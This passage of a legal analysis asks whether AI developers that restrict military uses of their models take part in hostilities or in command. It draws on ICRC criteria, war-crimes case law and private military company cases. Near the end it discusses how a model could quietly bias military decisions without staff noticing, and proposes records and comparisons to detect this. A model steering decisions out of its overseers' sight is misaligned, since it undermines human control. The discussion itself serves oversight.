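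### Switching off a model during an operation

A developer that cuts off a running model does more than decline to help. The ICRC counts disturbing an army's logistics or communications as military harm, and a sudden shutdown during a raid could cause similar harm. If the raid failed because of the shutdown, the harm would arguably have followed in one causal step, and only belligerent nexus would remain to be decided.

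The nexus would be obvious if the company's staff had arranged the shutdown with the enemy, and absent if an automatic system had cut off the service over an unpaid bill. The difficult case is an executive who stops a raid because he thinks it is wrong. His sympathies don't matter, and stopping the raid does help the other side. But the act must also have the purpose of supporting that side, and it is hard to say that a company is supporting one side if it would have stopped the same raid by any customer. The nexus is probably missing, though a military lawyer could argue otherwise.

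The ICRC's treatment of voluntary human shields offers a rough comparison. Civilians who physically block advancing troops may be taking a direct part in hostilities. Civilians who stand near a target during an air campaign usually can't stop the bombs and only make the attack harder to justify legally. The ICRC does not treat that legal obstacle as direct participation. An exclusion backed only by a contract is also a legal obstacle, since the officer's request would still go through. A remote switch is closer to a physical obstacle. The comparison can't settle much because the ICRC's experts disagreed about human shields, but it does distinguish forbidding a use from being able to prevent it.

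### Approving a particular strike

Suppose instead that the officer's headquarters asks the company for an exception and an employee grants it. The likely harm now falls on the enemy and is plainly meant to help the United States, so whether the employee took part in hostilities depends on causation.

The employee's approval concerns one strike, comes while the staff are preparing it, and lets them use the model for it, which suggests that the approval is part of the operation. But the employee has only permitted the use of a product, and the commander still decides whether to strike. Even if the strike could not happen without the approval, the ICRC does not treat indispensability as sufficient. A lot depends on what the employee considers. He does some of the planners' work if he weighs the target, the risk to bystanders and the chance of success, but stays fairly remote from the strike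 if he only checks whether the request meets a written standard.

The American approach makes it easier to find direct participation, because the Department of Defense lists authorising a combat operation as an example of it. The company's lawyers would answer that it authorised a use of software and left the operation to the commander. An enemy might not accept that distinction, especially after the department accused the company of wanting an approval role.

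A developer that considers requests for exceptions to its usage restrictions risks a different legal problem with each answer. Refusing a commander's request keeps the company out of hostilities but can make its role an inherently governmental function. Approving the request leaves the commander free to act but brings the employee who approves it closer to taking part in hostilities. The developer avoids both problems if it keeps to a fixed exclusion.

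Under the manual, a civilian leader outside the armed forces is also a lawful target if his responsibilities include operational command or control of them, and the Pentagon's lawyers give the President as an example. If Anthropic had taken over part of that command, an enemy could use this rule to justify an attack on its chief executive. That would be a strange consequence of declining to supply a product for two uses, and it suggests that the officials who accused the company of seizing a veto meant something much looser than command in this sense.

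### Engineers who adapt a tool for an operation

The officer's drones could depend on the work of three engineers. The first trains a general-purpose model that can recognise vehicles, among thousands of other things. The second uses it to build recognition software for the whole drone fleet. The third joins the planning staff the night before a strike and adjusts the software to pick out a particular column of trucks on a particular road.

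Under the ICRC's criteria, the engineer who adjusts the software for the strike takes a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's list of integral contributions includes identifying targets, analysing tactical intelligence for attacking forces, and helping troops to carry out a specific operation. The engineer who trained the general model does not take a direct part, and the engineer who built the fleet's software normally doesn't either, because the ICRC treats weapons design as indirect participation. Under the American approach, the fleet engineer might count as a direct participant if the software were important enough and her work were close enough to its use.

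They also differ on how long the engineer with the planning staff remains a target. On the narrow view, she regains her protection once she leaves the operation. On the broad view, the period can run from the first planning until after the strike. Hathaway and colleagues give the example of a programmer who writes malware to disrupt enemy military communications, and who could be targetable for months on the broadest reading. On that reading, an engineer who retunes a targeting tool every week might be targetable for as long as she keeps the job.

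Yet she has no command. She doesn't choose the trucks, and the planning staff can ignore her advice or send her home. She is more exposed to attack than anyone else at the developer, and she may have no say in which uses her company allows.

### Whether operating a system is closer to the fighting than restricting it

These cases support the claim that a developer comes closer to taking part in hostilities by helping to operate a military system than by limiting its use. For example, a developer that sends engineers to help with autonomous strikes is closer to taking part than one that objects to the strikes and stays out of them.

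Hathaway and colleagues describe Elon Musk as a possible counterexample. He controls the satellite internet service Starlink and reportedly restricted its use in some areas to prevent attacks on Crimea. They think he keeps his protection under the narrow approach. Under the broad one, they suggest that his personal decisions about where and when Ukraine could use the service might connect him to its military use more directly than routine maintenance connects his employees. If so, someone who restricts a system could be more directly connected to hostilities than the people who run it.

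But they base the possible loss of protection on Musk's part in directing and enabling a network that Ukrainian forces needed. Russia would object to the service he kept switched on, since withholding it in other areas did Russia no harm. Loss of protection seems to depend on continuing control over military use. A restriction can be a sign of such control, as his was, but a fixed exclusion that nobody at the company applies to particular operations is not.

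The claim also depends on how a developer enforces its limits. To check whether the military is respecting them, the developer has to see what the military is doing, and a company that monitors compliance from inside the operations room is closer to hostilities than one that relies on its contract alone. If one of OpenAI's cleared engineers reads targeting requests to check for violations and then helps to reword them, she is close to the operation. Anthropic, which could not see Claude Gov's prompts, had nobody in that position.

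The table applies both approaches to the main cases. Most entries are inferences from the ICRC's and the Pentagon's rules, because neither organization was writing about model developers.

| What the developer's staff do | ICRC's criteria | American approach |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain a fixed exclusion | Not direct participation | Not direct participation |
| Train a model to refuse some requests | Not direct participation | Not direct participation |
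| Refuse an exception for one strike | Not direct participation | Very unlikely |
| Switch off a model during an operation | Only if the purpose is to support the enemy | Probably the same |
| Approve an exception for one strike | Doubtful, unless they judge the operation itself | Arguable, as authorising an operation |
| Develop a general-purpose model | Not direct participation | Unlikely, unless its importance is exceptional |
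| Tune a targeting tool for one strike | Direct participation | Direct participation |

### Iran's list and the debate over Palantir's employees

The question of when an engineer becomes a target became a practical one in 2026. On March 31, a month into the war that the United States and Israel had launched against Iran, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named eighteen American technology companies as "legitimate targets", including Palantir, Intel, Tesla, Microsoft and Google. The Guards said the companies were central to designing and tracking assassination targets. They told employees to evacuate and anyone living within a kilometre to seek safety. Iranian drones had already struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on March 1.

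In *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon, a doctoral candidate at Newcastle University, applies the ICRC's three criteria to Palantir's staff. Press reports, citing unnamed sources, said that US forces had used Palantir's systems to identify potential targets in Iran. Palantir says that its Maven software makes no lethal decisions and that people choose and approve the targets. But the company places civilian engineers with its clients to set up and configure the software.

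Keskin Kalyon concludes that most of Palantir's employees keep their protection from attack, including those who work on its general AI infrastructure or in human resources. Employees who help operate Palantir's Maven or Gotham systems to supply real-time tactical intelligence for specific operations lose that protection while they do so. The company's contracts and its chief executive's statements may show which side it supports, but the law does not attribute that purpose to every employee, so someone who maintains Palantir's software for hospitals is in a different position from someone who works on the Iran campaign.

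The most contestable part of the analysis is how specific the operation must be. Keskin Kalyon thinks it is enough that an engineer helps operate the system for the US targeting campaign, even without knowing which strikes will follow. The post draws on the legal scholar Nils Melzer's argument that someone who trains fighters can take a direct part in hostilities without knowing exactly when or where the attack will happen. This argument fits an engineer whose system produces target lists every day well. But the ICRC requires a "concrete and coordinated tactical operation", and a campaign of many strikes is much broader than that. If work on the campaign as a whole were enough, it would be hard to exclude mechanics and suppliers whom the ICRC means to protect.

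Michael Schmitt, another scholar of the laws of war, would go further and ask how critical the person's work is to the use of violence. He made a similar argument about the Iranian nuclear scientists whom Israel attacked in Operation Rising Lion. According to the Völkerrechtsblog post, however, a state can too easily apply such a test to suit itself, because it would make a target of any specialist whose skills an army badly needs. This objection is persuasive and matters particularly for AI suppliers. The Pentagon complains that it depends too heavily on companies it can't command. If being critical to the war effort made people targets, that dependence would put those companies' engineers in danger, whether or not the companies restricted how their AI was used.

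Anthropic was also connected to the campaign, since Palantir's chief executive confirmed that Claude was running in Palantir's systems during the war. Under the ICRC's criteria, this does not make the people who trained Claude lawful targets, because they built a general capability and could neither see nor direct what Palantir's customers did with it.

Hathaway and colleagues argue that the broad American view of when civilians are taking part in hostilities developed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with people who built and planted roadside bombs as the typical case. They argue that this view now exposes large numbers of civilians to attack because they help a war effort through their phones and computers, and they want the United States to reconsider it. The Pentagon's suppliers have reason to agree, because an enemy can cite the Pentagon's manual to justify attacking them.

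In July 2023, the Department of Defense updated its Law of War Manual to describe a legal duty to presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise. Being on a company's staff list would not be enough to overcome that presumption. An engineer can still die in a lawful attack on the building where she works if the building is a military objective, but the attacker has to count her as a civilian when judging whether the expected harm is excessive.

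### Executives in the Army Reserve

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new Army Reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI who was then advising Thinking Machines Lab.

Direct participation is the wrong test for reservists while they are serving. The Department of Defense treats members of the armed forces as lawful targets even when they are asleep, because the force can give them a combat role at any time. Reservists' status between periods of duty is less clear, but a common view is that those who have returned to civilian life count as civilians until the force calls them up again.

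A commission also changes the answer on command, because it gives an executive the military rank he lacked as a civilian. But the commission applies only to him. When the Army commissioned Weil, OpenAI gained no authority over troops, and its usage policy did not become a military order. If one of these officers took part in a decision about his own company's model, an assessor would need to establish whether he was acting as an officer or as an executive.

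### When a superior answers for other people's crimes

The law on superior responsibility comes closer to defining command, because it has to identify who was in charge. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes a military commander liable if four conditions hold:

1. Forces under his effective command and control, or effective authority and control, committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
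2. The crime resulted from his failure to control them properly.
3. He knew that they were committing or about to commit it or, in the circumstances, should have known.
4. He failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in his power to prevent or stop it, or to refer it to the authorities.

The same standard applies to a person who is "effectively acting as a military commander" without the title. The mental element is stricter for other superiors, such as civilian officials and managers, who must have known of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. The crime must also concern activities within their effective responsibility and control.

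The International Criminal Court can try only individuals, so it could charge an executive but not a company. The United States has not joined, but the court claims jurisdiction over crimes committed on a member state's territory, even by citizens of non-member states. The definition of a superior in the court's statute is more useful for judging usage restrictions than the prospect of a trial.

### Influence is not enough: Čelebići and Musema

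The leading decision came from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and concerned the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia, where guards killed and abused Serb detainees in 1992. Zejnil Delalić had coordinated between the civilian authorities and the armed forces in the area, and prosecutors argued that his influence made him responsible for the guards. In 2001 the appeals judges upheld his acquittal. They held that a superior's liability requires effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, and that "substantial influence" short of this is not enough. The tribunal convicted the camp's commander, Zdravko Mucić, who did have effective control.

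Much of what the government says about Anthropic describes influence in this sense. A developer affects what a headquarters can do easily, and if the headquarters depends on the developer's model, that influence may be substantial. But the developer can't discipline the officers who use the model or order them to do anything.

A developer that can turn off its model remotely could stop some of the crimes soldiers were using the model to commit. That gives the company a material ability to prevent crimes, but it doesn't make the company a superior, because the ability has to exist within a relationship of superior and subordinate. The same tribunal explained in its 2007 *Halilović* appeal judgment that a police officer may be able to prevent and punish crimes in his district, but this does not make him the superior of everyone who commits one there.

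However, a business executive can be a superior. Alfred Musema ran a state tea factory in Rwanda during the 1994 genocide, and some of his employees took part in massacres of Tutsi. In 2000 the UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted him both for his own acts and as the employees' superior, citing his legal and financial control over them, including the power to appoint and dismiss them. The judges added that he could have acted to prevent the use of the factory's vehicles and uniforms in the attacks.

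The tribunal did not extend this to other local people, including workers on village tea plantations. They saw Musema as a powerful man, but the judges were not satisfied that he had actual authority over them. Soldiers who use a developer's model are more like these local people than like Musema's employees. The government could point out that control over equipment, here the vehicles, mattered in the case, but it mattered as a measure available to a man who already had authority over the people using it.

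Musema's conviction is more directly relevant to a developer's own staff. If engineers whom a company had sent to a targeting cell knowingly took part in war crimes, a manager who ignored clear reports about it could be liable as their superior, because he can dismiss or recall them. A company rule that kept its engineers out of targeting work would lower that risk, so here too restricting a system is safer than operating it.

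### The argument that developers are commanders

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, argue that the law should treat more people as commanders. They are concerned about systems that recommend targets while leaving the formal decision to a person. Their main examples are Gospel and Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza. According to press reports they cite, Lavender scored Palestinians from 1 to 100 on their resemblance to militants and at first flagged as many as 37,000 men, with an error rate of up to ten percent. When officers under pressure approve such recommendations quickly, whoever selected the data and set the threshold may have already made the real choice.

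Scharf and Bazzy therefore reason that an AI system works as a "digital subordinate". A commander traditionally has to train his subordinates, intervene to prevent their crimes and discipline them afterwards. For an AI system, training becomes careful design and testing, and intervention becomes monitoring with the means to override or halt the system. Discipline falls on the people responsible, since nobody can punish a program. Developers, procurement officers and operators each control a different layer of the system, so Scharf and Bazzy regard each as a "de facto commander" who could be criminally liable for failing in these duties. Scharf and Bazzy also favour the negligence standard that applies to military commanders.

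This is the most developed legal argument for treating a developer as a participant in command, and it addresses a real problem. If a targeting system consistently mistakes farmers for fighters, the people who built it carelessly may deserve more blame than a lieutenant who had a few seconds to check each result.

Article 28 is hard to apply to a model because of the word "subordinate". It makes a superior liable for crimes that forces or subordinates commit, and a model can't commit a crime because it can't have the required guilty mind. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI lacks agency and intent, and they cite an article in which Guido Acquaviva notes that the human-centred wording of Article 28 complicates its use for autonomous weapons. The maker of a rifle that fires to the left may be at fault for the defect, but is not the rifle's commander. A model is far more complicated and can shape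 decisions in ways a rifle can't, which is a reason to hold its makers to high standards of design. Negligence and complicity seem better suited to that purpose than command responsibility.

Lavender, their main example, also fits private developers poorly. It came from Unit 8200, part of the Israeli army, so its developers worked inside a military hierarchy. An intelligence source they quoted said that the numbers kept changing because "it depends on where you set the bar" for who counts as a Hamas operative. If the army set the bar, it made the most important decision. Their negligence standard also would not carry over easily to a private company, since Article 28 requires civilian superiors to have known of a crime or consciously disregarded clear information about it.

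Even if a court accepted the whole theory, it would give the government little help against usage restrictions. On Scharf and Bazzy's account, a developer becomes a commander by designing and controlling a system that influences targeting. A developer could do that under an "any lawful use" clause as easily as under a list of exclusions. It would then have a commander's duty to prevent unlawful results. If it believed its model was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, it could hardly meet that duty by supplying the model for such warfare without limits.

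## What private military company cases show about who was in command

A private military company sells armed force, military advice or close support to armed forces. Critics of AI developers can point to such companies as a warning, because in several wars a business did direct soldiers. In others it only guarded people or watched video. Four questions help to tell the cases apart:

- Who chose the objectives?
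- Who could give orders to soldiers?
- Who could discipline the contractors?
- Could the state stop them?

### Executive Outcomes in Sierra Leone, 1995–1996

By early 1995 the rebels of the Revolutionary United Front had come within about 20 kilometres of Freetown, Sierra Leone's capital. The army was in no state to stop them, and some of its soldiers looted alongside the rebels. The country's military ruler, Valentine Strasser, hired Executive Outcomes, a South African company that recruited from the elite units of the apartheid-era army. Fifty of its men arrived in May 1995 (Douglas, *Fighting for diamonds*), and its strength later varied between 80 and 350 (Hough, *A study of peacekeeping, peace-enforcement and private military companies in Sierra Leone*).

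The company and the army set up a joint headquarters, which planned a three-phase campaign to break the siege of Freetown, clear the diamond fields around Koindu, and find and destroy the rebels' headquarters. They had largely done so by the end of 1995. The government also made requests, such as to clear the area around a titanium mine whose taxes were supposed to pay the company's fees. The state and the company therefore seem to have chosen the objectives together.

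The company also had a large part in giving orders. Hough describes its mandate as "devising and leading operations", with a local hunters' militia, the Kamajors, supplying most of the fighters. In October 1995, the Christian Science Monitor's *Why Africa's Armies Open Arms To Elite Fighters From S. Africa* reported that the company's officers trained troops and planned battles but denied fighting except in self-defence. That denial is hard to believe, since Douglas describes the company hunting rebels with helicopter-borne assault troops, and Refworld's *Sierra Leone* also concludes that its men did much active fighting.

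The government did keep some control. Hough writes that it limited the company to training 150 soldiers, perhaps because it feared a coup. The limit can't have held throughout, because Douglas lists single courses for 300 recruits or more. The government apparently left the company to discipline its own men.

Sierra Leone also had the legal power to end the arrangement, and it did so. In November 1996 the rebels signed a peace agreement that required foreign forces to leave, and the contract with Executive Outcomes ended in January 1997. But the state had no force that could replace the company, and four months later a coup overthrew the elected government. Hough writes that the company's own intelligence had predicted a coup.

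The company's loyalties were also mixed. Executives of a mining firm, Branch Energy, introduced the company to Strasser and negotiated its contract. Shortly afterwards, Branch Energy obtained a 25-year lease on diamond deposits at Koindu, which Executive Outcomes had just helped to recapture. Douglas finds a formal business link between the two firms difficult to prove. Diamonds paid for the rebellion, so retaking the fields was also sound strategy, and the mining interest doesn't show that anyone distorted the plan. But an outsider could not easily tell whose interest had come first.

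### Sandline in Papua New Guinea, 1997

Papua New Guinea went further and put a transfer of command in writing. Secessionists on the island of Bougainville had shut the Panguna copper mine, and the army had failed to defeat them. On January 31, 1997, the government signed a secret US$36 million contract with Sandline International, a British-based company (Devpolicy's *A matter of conscience* (2023)). Sandline was to bring a strike force of 70, crewed attack helicopters, and weapons. It would train a special forces unit and then attack the rebels alongside the national army.

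The state chose the primary objective, which was to make the rebel army "militarily ineffective" and recover the mine. On rank and orders the contract was unusually explicit:

- Sandline's personnel would become special constables but hold military ranks matching their positions in the company.
- They would be "entitled to give orders to junior ranks as may be necessary" for their duties.
- The state would instruct its own forces to cooperate fully with Sandline's commanders.
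- The head of the army and Sandline's commander would jointly decide where the company's people and equipment went.
- Sandline's commanders could curtail any planned operation that they judged a security leak had compromised.

The clause about orders gave Sandline's employees lawful authority over soldiers, at least on paper. The clause about leaks let a Sandline commander call off an operation on his own judgment. Nothing in the published record of the Anthropic dispute resembles the first clause. The alleged telephone calls for exceptions partly resemble the second, because in both arrangements a company would judge an individual mission. But Sandline could stop an operation it was about to carry out, while Anthropic would have been deciding whether to allow an excluded use of its product.

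Sandline never used these powers in battle. On March 17 the army's commander, Brigadier General Jerry Singirok, announced that he had "cancelled all further activities" with the company, and soldiers loyal to him detained about 40 of its men (Dixon 1997, *Widespread opposition, defiance sink Chan's mercenary adventure*). The Independent quoted him saying that "as commander" he was "not going to play the game". The prime minister, Julius Chan, called this a constitutional breach and said Singirok had to obey orders, whatever he thought of the policy. Chan suspended the contract after days of protests (Los Angeles Times, *Government Halts Mercenary Contract*).

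The contractors were easy to stop because a few dozen foreigners could not resist an army. The country's senior soldier was the one who defied civilian command. His mutiny had popular support, but it shows that the danger in such arrangements does not always come from the company.

A later Commission of Inquiry found that the finance minister, Chris Haiveta, had no power to sign the contract, because contracts above five million kina needed the head of state's signature. He had also treated the price as a hundred separate parcels of 500,000 kina each to avoid a public tender. International arbitrators still ruled for the company in October 1998 and ordered Papua New Guinea to pay the balance of the fee. A state that agrees to arbitration with a foreign company may therefore have to pay under a contract that its own law did not allow the minister to sign.

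### Blackwater at Najaf, April 2004

Blackwater, an American security company, supplied guards to the US occupation authorities in Iraq and later to the State Department. On April 4, 2004, hundreds of militiamen attacked the occupation's headquarters in Najaf. According to the Washington Post report quoted in *Guns for Hire Repelled Najaf Attack* (2004), eight of the company's commandos repelled them. Blackwater sent its own helicopters with ammunition before US reinforcements could arrive, and the helicopters flew out a wounded Marine.

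The US authorities had set the objective of protecting the building and the people in it. Nobody had given Blackwater authority over soldiers, but that seems to have mattered little on the roof. Corporal Lonnie Young, the Marine who was wounded, later recalled that he had a target in his sights and held his fire until Blackwater's men gave the call to shoot. If his memory is right, a contractor gave a serviceman something very like an order, and the serviceman followed it because the contractor was organising the defence.

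The Post called this a "gray zone" between the guards' formal role as bodyguards and the reality of a war zone (reproduced in OODA Loop, 2004). Written roles are therefore incomplete evidence of who is in command, and an assessor should also ask who was present and whom the soldiers listened to. In this case the informal authority lasted for one battle, and the military could have taken over as soon as it had an officer and enough troops there.

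### Nisour Square, September 2007

On September 16, 2007, a Blackwater convoy working for the State Department opened fire with automatic weapons and grenade launchers in Nisour Square, a crowded traffic circle in Baghdad. At least 17 Iraqis died and 20 others were injured. Prosecutors said the guards had defied US government orders by being in the area and had shot some people who were trying to surrender or flee (Meyer, 2008, *Guards defied orders, U.S. says*).

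The State Department chose the convoy's general task, protecting diplomats. The guards had no authority over soldiers, and US commanders in Iraq had very little authority over the guards. Fainaru's *The Private Armies of Iraq* (2007) reported that Blackwater worked under State Department authority that exempted it from the military's rules for other security firms. Iraqi courts could not try the guards for acts performed under their contracts, because a 2004 order from the occupation authorities gave contractors immunity. Washington could waive the immunity, but The Christian Science Monitor's *US soldiers* reported that the United Nations mission in Iraq knew of no case in which it had.

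That left the company, which could dismiss its guards, and the US federal courts. The prosecutions took more than a decade:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2008 | The Justice Department announces charges against five guards. A sixth, Jeremy Ridgeway, pleads guilty and cooperates. |
| December 2009 | A judge dismisses the case because prosecutors relied on statements that the guards had made under threat of dismissal. |
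| April 2011 | An appeals court revives it. |
| October 2014 | A jury convicts Nicholas Slatten of murder, and Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard of manslaughter and other crimes. |
| August 2017 | The appeals court orders a new trial for Slatten and new sentences for the others. |
| December 2018 | Another jury convicts Slatten of murder. He later receives a life sentence. |
| December 2020 | President Trump pardons all four men. |

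The defence had argued that the courts had no jurisdiction because the relevant statute covered only contractors who supported the Pentagon's mission, and these guards worked for the State Department. The appeals court rejected that argument in 2017, but it had taken ten years to settle whether anyone could punish the guards.

The State Department could in principle have stopped using Blackwater the next day, but it suspended its diplomats' road convoys for a few days and then resumed them with Blackwater guards. It renewed the company's contract in April 2008. Iraq's government wanted the company gone but did not finally refuse it a licence until 2009.

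### Contract analysts and the Uruzgan airstrike, February 2010

A contractor can also influence an attack by describing what is on a screen. In *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors*, Dickinson explains that contractors often review live drone footage and may recognise patterns on the ground better than their military counterparts because they stay in the job longer. The US Air Force says that contractors don't make targeting decisions, but Dickinson thinks their analysis "can often shade into decision-making", and cites a 2013 Washington Post report that a contractor watching live video had essentially directed a Navy SEAL to a target.

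The strike in the Afghan province of Uruzgan on February 21, 2010 tests that claim. An American special forces team was on the ground, and a Predator drone crew in Nevada was following three vehicles it suspected of carrying insurgents. Video analysts in Florida sent the crew assessments by text message. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, later reported that the lead analyst worked for a contractor, SAIC. The ground commander, an Army captain, approved an attack, and helicopters fired on the vehicles, which were carrying civilians. The US military's investigation put the dead at up to 23, and Afghan officials counted more.

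The analysts had reported seeing children, but the drone crew questioned the reports, and the description the captain heard made the group sound like adult fighters and adolescents. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, blamed the crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting. The military reprimanded several officers.

The contractor had no authority over the crew, the captain or the helicopters. Military personnel chose the objective, gave every order and could have stopped at any point. The case therefore only partly supports the fear that private analysts decide who dies. The analysts' warning might have saved the passengers if it had carried more weight. But the captain could not see the footage and depended on other people's descriptions of it, so a wrong report from the analysts could have been just as deadly.

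### Wagner up to the June 2023 mutiny

Wagner is the closest modern example of a private company that challenged a state's military command. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a Russian businessman, financed and later led it. From 2014, it fought in Ukraine, Syria, Libya and several other African countries. Russian law did not allow private military companies, which let the government deny responsibility for Wagner. When Wagner fighters and Syrian government forces attacked a US position near Khasham, Syria, in February 2018, Russian officers told the Americans that the attackers were not theirs. US aircraft and artillery then killed many of the attackers.

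The Kremlin decided which wars Wagner fought, but Prigozhin's commanders had great freedom in how they fought them. In January 2023 the White House estimated that Wagner had about 50,000 people in Ukraine, including 40,000 convicts recruited from prisons. Wagner led the assault on Bakhmut, which fell in May. It commanded its own formations and punished its own men, sometimes by killing them. In November 2022 a channel associated with the company published a video of a deserter being murdered with a sledgehammer, and Prigozhin praised it. In early June 2023 Wagner fighters seized a Russian lieutenant colonel and published footage of his interrogation.

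The state could put pressure on Wagner. It supplied the ammunition, and President Vladimir Putin later said it had paid Wagner 86 billion roubles, about $1 billion, in the year to May 2023. On June 10 the defence ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by July 1, which would have put Wagner's fighters under the ministry's command. Prigozhin refused. On June 23 and 24 his forces took over the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, shot down Russian aircraft and drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow. They turned back after the president of Belarus brokered a deal.

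Russia could cut off Wagner's money and shells, but it could not quickly disarm tens of thousands of men who answered to their employer.

### The answers side by side

The table includes Anthropic's supply of Claude Gov for comparison.

| Case | Who chose the objectives | Authority over soldiers | Who could discipline the contractors | Could the state stop them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Outcomes, 1995–1996 | Government and company together | Company officers planned and led operations | Apparently the company | Yes, but it had no replacement |
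| Sandline, 1997 | Government, with joint planning | Yes, under the contract | Company, with no detailed procedure for the state | Yes. The army detained them |
| Blackwater at Najaf, 2004 | US authorities | None formally, some during the battle | Mainly the company | Yes, once troops arrived |
| Blackwater at Nisour Square, 2007 | State Department | None | The company and, after long delay, US courts | In law yes, but the department depended on them |
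| Video analysts, Uruzgan, 2010 | US military | None | The employer, with the military able to remove them from the work | Yes |
| Wagner, to June 2023 | Kremlin, with wide freedom for the company | Over its own large force | The company | Only with great difficulty |
| Anthropic and Claude Gov | US military | None | Anthropic, for its own staff | The Pentagon can stop using the model, but cannot order Anthropic to lift an exclusion |

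Only Sandline had formal authority over a state's soldiers, though Executive Outcomes came close in practice. Wagner had effective control of its own army. At Nisour Square, the failure was that nobody with authority controlled the contractors, who commanded no soldiers themselves.

### What governments changed afterwards

In October 2006 the US Congress extended military law to more contractors. Until then, the Uniform Code of Military Justice had covered civilians accompanying the forces in the field only in a declared war, and the US had not declared war since the Second World War. Senator Lindsey Graham added a short clause to the annual defence bill extending this coverage to "contingency operations", the legal category for wars such as those in Iraq and Afghanistan. A commander could now, in principle, send a contractor to a court-martial.

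The Pentagon did not issue detailed guidance on court-martialing contractors until March 2008, and prosecutors have rarely used the power. In 2008 a court-martial convicted Alaa Mohammad Ali, an interpreter who had stabbed another contractor in Iraq, and the military's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. It remained doubtful whether the power covered guards who worked for the State Department, because they were not clearly accompanying an armed force.

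After Nisour Square, the Pentagon and the State Department addressed that gap in December 2007 by agreeing on common standards for security contractors in Iraq, including rules on the use of force, coordination of convoys with the military, and the reporting and investigation of shootings. In January 2008 Congress required regulations on how the government selects, trains, equips and supervises private guards in combat areas. Human Rights First's *Private Security Contractors at War* (2008) argued that the larger problem was the government's unwillingness to prosecute under existing laws. The Nisour Square case gives that argument some support, although the eventual prosecution also ran into legal difficulties.

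The international response was the *Montreux Document*, which Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross developed and 17 states, including the United States, endorsed in September 2008. It restates existing obligations and recommends practices, but it is not a treaty. It covers states that hire private military and security companies, states where they operate, and states where they are based. A state that hires such a company keeps its duties under the laws of war and may not hand over work that those laws assign to a state official, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp.

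The document covers companies that guard people, operate weapons systems, hold prisoners, or advise and train forces. An AI developer whose engineers helped run a targeting system might fall within that description, but one that only licensed a model and sent no staff probably would not. These reforms were meant to bring armed or embedded people under orders and make someone accountable for them, and they offer little guidance on a supplier that declines a use.

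### How far the comparison reaches

Private military companies supplied armed people who could act without orders or against them, as the guards in Baghdad did, or obey their employer against the state, as Wagner's fighters did. A developer with usage restrictions supplies a tool and refuses some uses of it. If a restriction is mistaken, a commander lacks a capability he may need, and people can die as a result, but the developer has not deployed an armed force.

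The remedies differ for the same reason. A state that can't control its guards needs a clear line of authority over them. More power to discipline a developer's staff wouldn't help a headquarters that can't get an exclusion lifted, because the staff haven't misbehaved. The headquarters needs a different model or another way to do the task. The disputes also ended differently, with Wagner marching on Moscow when Russia tried to absorb it and Anthropic filing lawsuits when the Pentagon excluded it.

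Part of the comparison holds, most clearly the client's dependence on the contractor. Sierra Leone and the State Department both had the right to dismiss a contractor, but neither had a replacement ready. Dixon reported, in a left-wing weekly that opposed the Sandline contract, that Papua New Guinea's soldiers weren't being trained on the company's weapons, so that only Sandline's men could have led an assault. The source is partisan, but the contract supports the claim in part, since it provided company crews for the helicopters. A headquarters that relies on a single language model could become similarly dependent.

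Divided loyalty is also a concern with AI developers. Executive Outcomes had ties to the diamond business. An AI developer has investors, employees and customers in other countries, and Anthropic openly cited its own values as a reason for its limits. A commander is entitled to know about such interests before he relies on the product. He can learn about one of them from a published exclusion, whereas Sierra Leone's public learned less than that about the mining firm's part in the war.

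In the Uruzgan strike, advice from analysts in Florida shaped the decision. A model that summarises drone footage does roughly what those analysts did. A restriction that kept the model out of strike decisions would reduce this influence.

### Why the comparison may understate a developer's influence

A private military company can affect only the places where it has people. The convoy at Nisour Square had 19 guards. A developer's decision about how to train a model affects every headquarters that installs that version, and it may affect thousands of small judgments about what to mention, what to rank first and what to leave out. There are witnesses when a guard exceeds his orders, but the staff may never notice that a model consistently makes one kind of option look less attractive, and the developer may not know either.

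On this view, the four questions miss the most important kind of influence because each is about who gave or disobeyed an order. A state can also control a private army more simply than it can control a model. Singirok could arrest Sandline's men, but arrests can't remove a tendency from a model's weights, and few companies can train a good enough replacement.

This argument is persuasive about developers in general, but it doesn't show that usage restrictions are a form of command, because a developer that imposed none would have the same hidden influence. A written restriction is the part of that influence an officer can see most easily.

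The argument does reveal a gap in the four questions. An assessor can fill it by also asking whether the military can tell when a model has changed a decision. The Pentagon could give the same planning problem to staff with and without the model, or to two models from different developers, and compare the options that reach the commander. At Uruzgan, investigators could reconstruct who had said what because the analysts' messages and the crew's conversations were recorded. A headquarters that uses a language model needs a similar record of what the staff asked the model, what it answered and what they passed on.

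## How US courts decide whether the military kept command over a contractor

People injured by contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan often sued the company because they could not sue the United States. The company usually replied that its staff had worked under military command and that a court could not hold it liable without interfering in a war. Judges then had to decide how much control the military had over the work. For some years, several federal appeals courts used a test that depended on whether the military "retains command authority", a phrase that either side in the argument over usage restrictions might quote. The Supreme Court rejected the test in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, decided 6–3 in April 2026.

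### Four defences

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many injuries that federal employees cause, but it keeps the government immune from claims "arising out of the combatant activities" of the armed forces in wartime. The Act excludes contractors from its definition of a federal agency, so the text of this exception does not cover them, but courts have extended it to them. In Koohi v. United States (1992), the Ninth Circuit dismissed claims against the maker of an air defence system on a Navy ship that had mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner. The court reasoned that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs force.

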